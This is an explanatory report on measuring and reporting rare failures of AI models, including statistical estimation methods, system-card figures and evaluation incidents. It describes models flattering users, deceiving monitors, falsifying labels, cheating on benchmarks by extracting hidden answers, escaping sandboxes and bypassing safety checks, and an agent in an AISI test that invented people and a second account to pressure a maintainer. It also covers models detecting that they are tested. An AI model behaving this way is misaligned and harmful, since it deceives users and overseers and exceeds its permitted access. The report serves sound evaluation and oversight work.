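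Wu and Hilton had earlier studied a simpler version of the problem at the Alignment Research Center, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They tried to estimate what share of random inputs would make a model produce a given output. Their models always chose the most likely next word piece, so each input either produced that output or didn't.

The researchers used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of artificial input, such as strings of random English words. The target outputs had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 model runs, too few for direct sampling to produce most of the target outputs even once.

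Of the two approaches, only importance sampling over inputs has to find inputs that produce the target. The main version of the other, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activations just before the output and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines the first part from every run with the second part from every other run. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

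Both approaches beat direct sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate. However, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimates a probability of zero for the rarest outputs because it finds no input that produces them. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate because parts that are uncorrelated can still depend on each other.

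Parulekar and Liu instead used multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If a tenth of the remaining cases pass each of six steps, one in a million passes all six. Their version works on the model's activations. It was more accurate than activation extrapolation on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation could score better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

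In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied splitting to prompts. Their method requires only a model's answers. They generate a batch of prompts, keep those with the most extreme answers, make small changes to them, and keep only the changed prompts whose answers are still at least that extreme. If they keep a tenth of the prompts in each of two rounds and 30 of the final 100 reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. They estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long answers, using as few as 200 evaluations.

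The method generates prompts by mapping random numbers to word pieces, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often real users will see the behaviour. The method also needs a graded measure, such as answer length. With a yes-or-no label, the tester has no way to choose which prompts to keep from a batch without failures.

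## How rare failures are reported, and what the numbers mean

Nearly all of these methods work only if someone has already defined the failure. OpenAI's release tests for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT did not measure the update's main fault, which was sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger or urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

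### A fault without a metric

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test sets, generally looked good before the company released a model update. The small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these vague concerns against the good results and released the update.

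This was a broad shift in behaviour that no metric tracked, not a rare failure hidden in an average, so a larger test would only have measured the same favourable results more precisely. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and it believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its A/B tests also measured thumbs ratings, so flattery may have raised the model's scores in those tests as well as its rewards in training.

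OpenAI then changed its release process. It now treats hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and it has committed to blocking one on qualitative evidence even when the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and publish known limitations with each update. The commitment does not specify how strong a tester's doubt has to be to block a launch. A vague impression is probably most useful as a reason to delay the launch until someone has defined and measured the problem.

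### Three low rates

Once a failure is defined, a developer can report how often it occurs. Reichherzer and colleagues cite three such results. A monitor flagged as deceptive 0.17% of the responses that o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave to about 100,000 synthetic prompts. In a 2025 study of training against scheming, a version of o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 rollouts. OpenAI reports 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra in a test of whether the model tries to get around a safety check.

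The o1 figure corresponds to about 170 flags, which gives a 95% interval of 0.14% to 0.20%. This interval does not account for the monitor's false alarms, which could make up all of the flags.

A response without a flag may not be honest. The monitor in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) has to answer "none" whenever the evidence does not clearly distinguish deception from an innocent explanation. It also never judges responses without a recoverable final answer, including refusals written as prose, so the denominator excludes them.

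For the 2,800 clean rollouts, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.11% on the failure rate. A model with a true rate of 0.17% would produce no failures in 2,800 rollouts less than 1% of the time. But this does not show that o4-mini is more honest than o1, because the two tests differed in their prompts, target behaviours and detection methods.

The third result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety testing document the company published with the model. When OpenAI's coding agent tries to run certain commands outside its sandbox, a second model can block them. Each rollout in the test starts just after such a block, and the agent fails if it retries a similar command or bypasses the second model. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of rollouts, including 0.3% in which it exploited gaps in the setup, while Astra failed in none.

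The text does not give the number of rollouts, but Sol's 0.3% means there were at least 286, since one case in 285 would round to 0.4%. If Astra had the same number, the upper limit on its failure rate is at most 1.0%. That is clearly better than Sol's 5%, but it could be almost ten times the limit for 2,800 clean rollouts.

The same card has a table of results for simulated office work, with several entries of 0.0% for Astra. Some of these are stronger evidence of improvement than others. Sol weakened security settings in 8.1% of its attempts, and at that rate even 100 attempts would almost certainly include a failure, so Astra's 0.0% is a real improvement. Sol circumvented restrictions in only 0.4% of attempts. A model with that rate would have about a 20% chance of no failures in 400 attempts, so 0.0% is weaker evidence there. An entry of 0.0% also does not mean that the model never fails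 in that way. Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of attempts without instructions on when to ask for the user's approval, and in 0.3% with them.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent taking a hacking test had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI then searched all 122 runs of the test with automated scanners and expert readers. In August, AISI's *Incident Report* listed 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs.

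Of the 122 runs, 10 went wrong, or 8.2%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 gives 15.6%, which overstates the share because one run can contain several actions. The 8.2% figure also combines seven models with very different results. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs and 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other run and its two actions.

| Model | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
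|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| The other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

These intervals assume independent runs, but one agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained line of activity. Without that first agent, some of the later runs might have been clean, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty.

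The 8.2% also applies only to an unusual setup. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

For this incident, the severity is more informative than the rate, because the count gives all 19 actions equal weight. In the worst case, the agent invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept its code. A human reviewer refused.

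AISI later turned the incident into a test that defines what counts as a failure and uses other language models to simulate the internet. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples (12.0%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. Because this one change to the instructions reduced the rate so much, a published rate is hard to interpret without the wording of the task.

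### Three time horizons for one model

How evaluators treat a failure can also change a model's main score. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a "50% time horizon". This is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the horizon in three ways:

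| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

A model's success rate can vary widely depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts five long tasks, solves one honestly, fails one and cheats on three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator excludes those attempts.

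METR's test has few long tasks that could settle the matter. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, so Sol ranks either below it or far above it, depending on how cheating is counted.

METR's standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures, which understates a model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Leaving out these attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model for finding the answer in the wrong place. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

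None of the three horizons measures how often Sol cheated. METR reports that it detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but it doesn't publish the rate. A developer deciding whether to trust Sol with unsupervised work would need that rate, preferably broken down by task length.

### Rare behaviour in current system cards

OpenAI's card for Astra reports failure rates from very different tests. In one, Astra tried to get round a barrier, such as an "access denied" message, in 19% of rollouts, compared with 64% for Sol. In another, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had each model write a new final turn. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, a rate of 0.063%. The two rates differ largely because the tests use different tasks and count different things as failures. OpenAI warns that even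 the lower rate isn't a direct measure of safety outside the company.

The replay is the best documented of these results. OpenAI gives the number of tasks and flags, defines "serious" as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, and describes four examples. Astra received 53% fewer flags than Sol, which received 73 on the same tasks. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for this reduction is about 30% to 69%.

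The monitor could still distort the comparison because it judges the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor were 47% as sensitive to Astra's misbehaviour as to Sol's, the true rates would be equal. OpenAI's evidence on this comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so a drop that large is possible in ordinary coding but not established. Astra's total flag rate was lower, but it was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

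Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra's rate of 0.17% matches the one for o1, but it describes many runs of one scenario instead of answers to a wide range of prompts. In 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning also included statements that it was being tested. Apollo therefore does not treat the low rates as substantial evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere.

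Test settings also matter when comparing rates. In a test with a planted server that agents should leave alone, OpenAI's card gives an attack rate of 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI's launch post gives 48% for what appears to be the same test. Astra's rate is zero in both. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

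Anthropic's summaries rely more on words. The overview in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the rate of harmless responses to single requests as slightly lower than for Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Naming the weak group is useful, but readers of the overview can't tell whether the model fails on one such request in 1,000 or one in 20. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on an audit with thousands of simulated scenarios, but this ranking doesn't show how often the model fails.

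A later Anthropic result is easier to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%. With 1,800 scenarios, the 95% interval around 3.1% is about 2.3% to 3.9%, so the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% could easily be chance, but the fall from 39% is far too large for that. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models, except its sibling Fable 5.2, to say it suspected it was being tested.

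Incidents can change a developer's judgement even when they don't yield a failure rate. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about models' behaviour in hacking tests.

### What a sound report contains

The next table shows a complete report on an invented failure, in which a coding agent deletes files outside the project folder when the disk is full.

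| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | a run with at least one such deletion (14 runs, 23 deletions) |
| Denominator | 6,000 runs, of which 120 crashed and 5,880 went to the judge |
| Sampling | 6,000 random tasks from one month of internal use, one run each, with the model version, instructions and reasoning effort |
| How the pattern came to light | clustering 1,000 earlier transcripts gave 40 candidate patterns, and the testers checked all 40 |
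| Confirmation on fresh data | the testers fixed the description before drawing the 6,000 tasks |
| Judge error | people read all 31 flagged runs and confirmed 14; the judge caught 45 of 50 planted cases |
| Rate and interval | 0.24% of judged runs (95% interval 0.13% to 0.40%), or about 0.26% after allowing for missed cases |
| Severity | three of the 14 runs destroyed files that had no backup |
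| Examples | the most severe case and three picked at random from the other 13 |

The 120 crashed runs could affect the estimated rate more than the uncertainty the interval covers. A full disk can crash a run, so the missing runs may be the ones with the failure. If all 120 included a deletion, the rate would be 2.2%, about nine times the reported figure. The testers should read those transcripts before they publish.

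Readers need the number of candidate patterns to judge the false discovery rate. They also need a separate count of severe cases, because a deleted temporary file and a lost database count equally in the overall rate. Three irreversible losses in 5,880 runs is about 500 per million runs. The 95% interval is wide, from about 100 to 1,500 per million, because there are only three cases. A developer can weigh that range against the drawbacks of a fix, such as requiring approval before any deletion outside the folder.

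When a test finds no failures, the report should give the count and the upper limit on the failure rate, for example "0 of 286, at most 1.0%". When the evidence is a single incident or a tester's unease, the report should describe what happened and how it was noticed, without inventing a rate.

### Publishing examples

Examples let readers check whether they agree with the judge. In one of the four that OpenAI describes, an agent found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. In another, the agent gave an hourly helper for fixing failed code checks more permissions than it needed. The total of 34 counts both equally, but many readers would consider the first worse. The choice of examples can also mislead, since a developer can pick the mildest cases and a critic the most alarming. A report should therefore state how its writers chose the examples.

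Real transcripts may contain private messages, passwords or company code. Removing names doesn't always protect people, because an unusual event is easy to recognise and anyone can search for a sentence quoted from a public website. Some transcripts also contain working attacks. Developers may also later train models on published examples, which makes tests built from those examples less informative.

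AISI's technical report shows how much a publisher can change while keeping an example useful. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces an extract in which placeholders stand in for people and accounts, and a summary replaces the model's own reasoning. Readers can still follow how the agent opened a second account to vouch for its own code and planned to delay that account's comment to make it look independent. But because they see only a summary of the reasoning, they have to rely on AISI's interpretation of what the model intended, which is one of the disputed points in the case.

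Outside reviewers can check originals that the public can't see. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's unedited reasoning under a confidentiality agreement, and AISI plans to have METR review its incident. The reviewer's independence matters. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on Sol before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. METR writes that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

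Concerns about privacy and misuse justify withholding a password, a person's messages or a prompt that reliably defeats a safeguard. They rarely justify omitting the number of runs, the judge's error rates or how the testers chose their tasks, because these details reveal nothing about any user and would do little to help an attacker.
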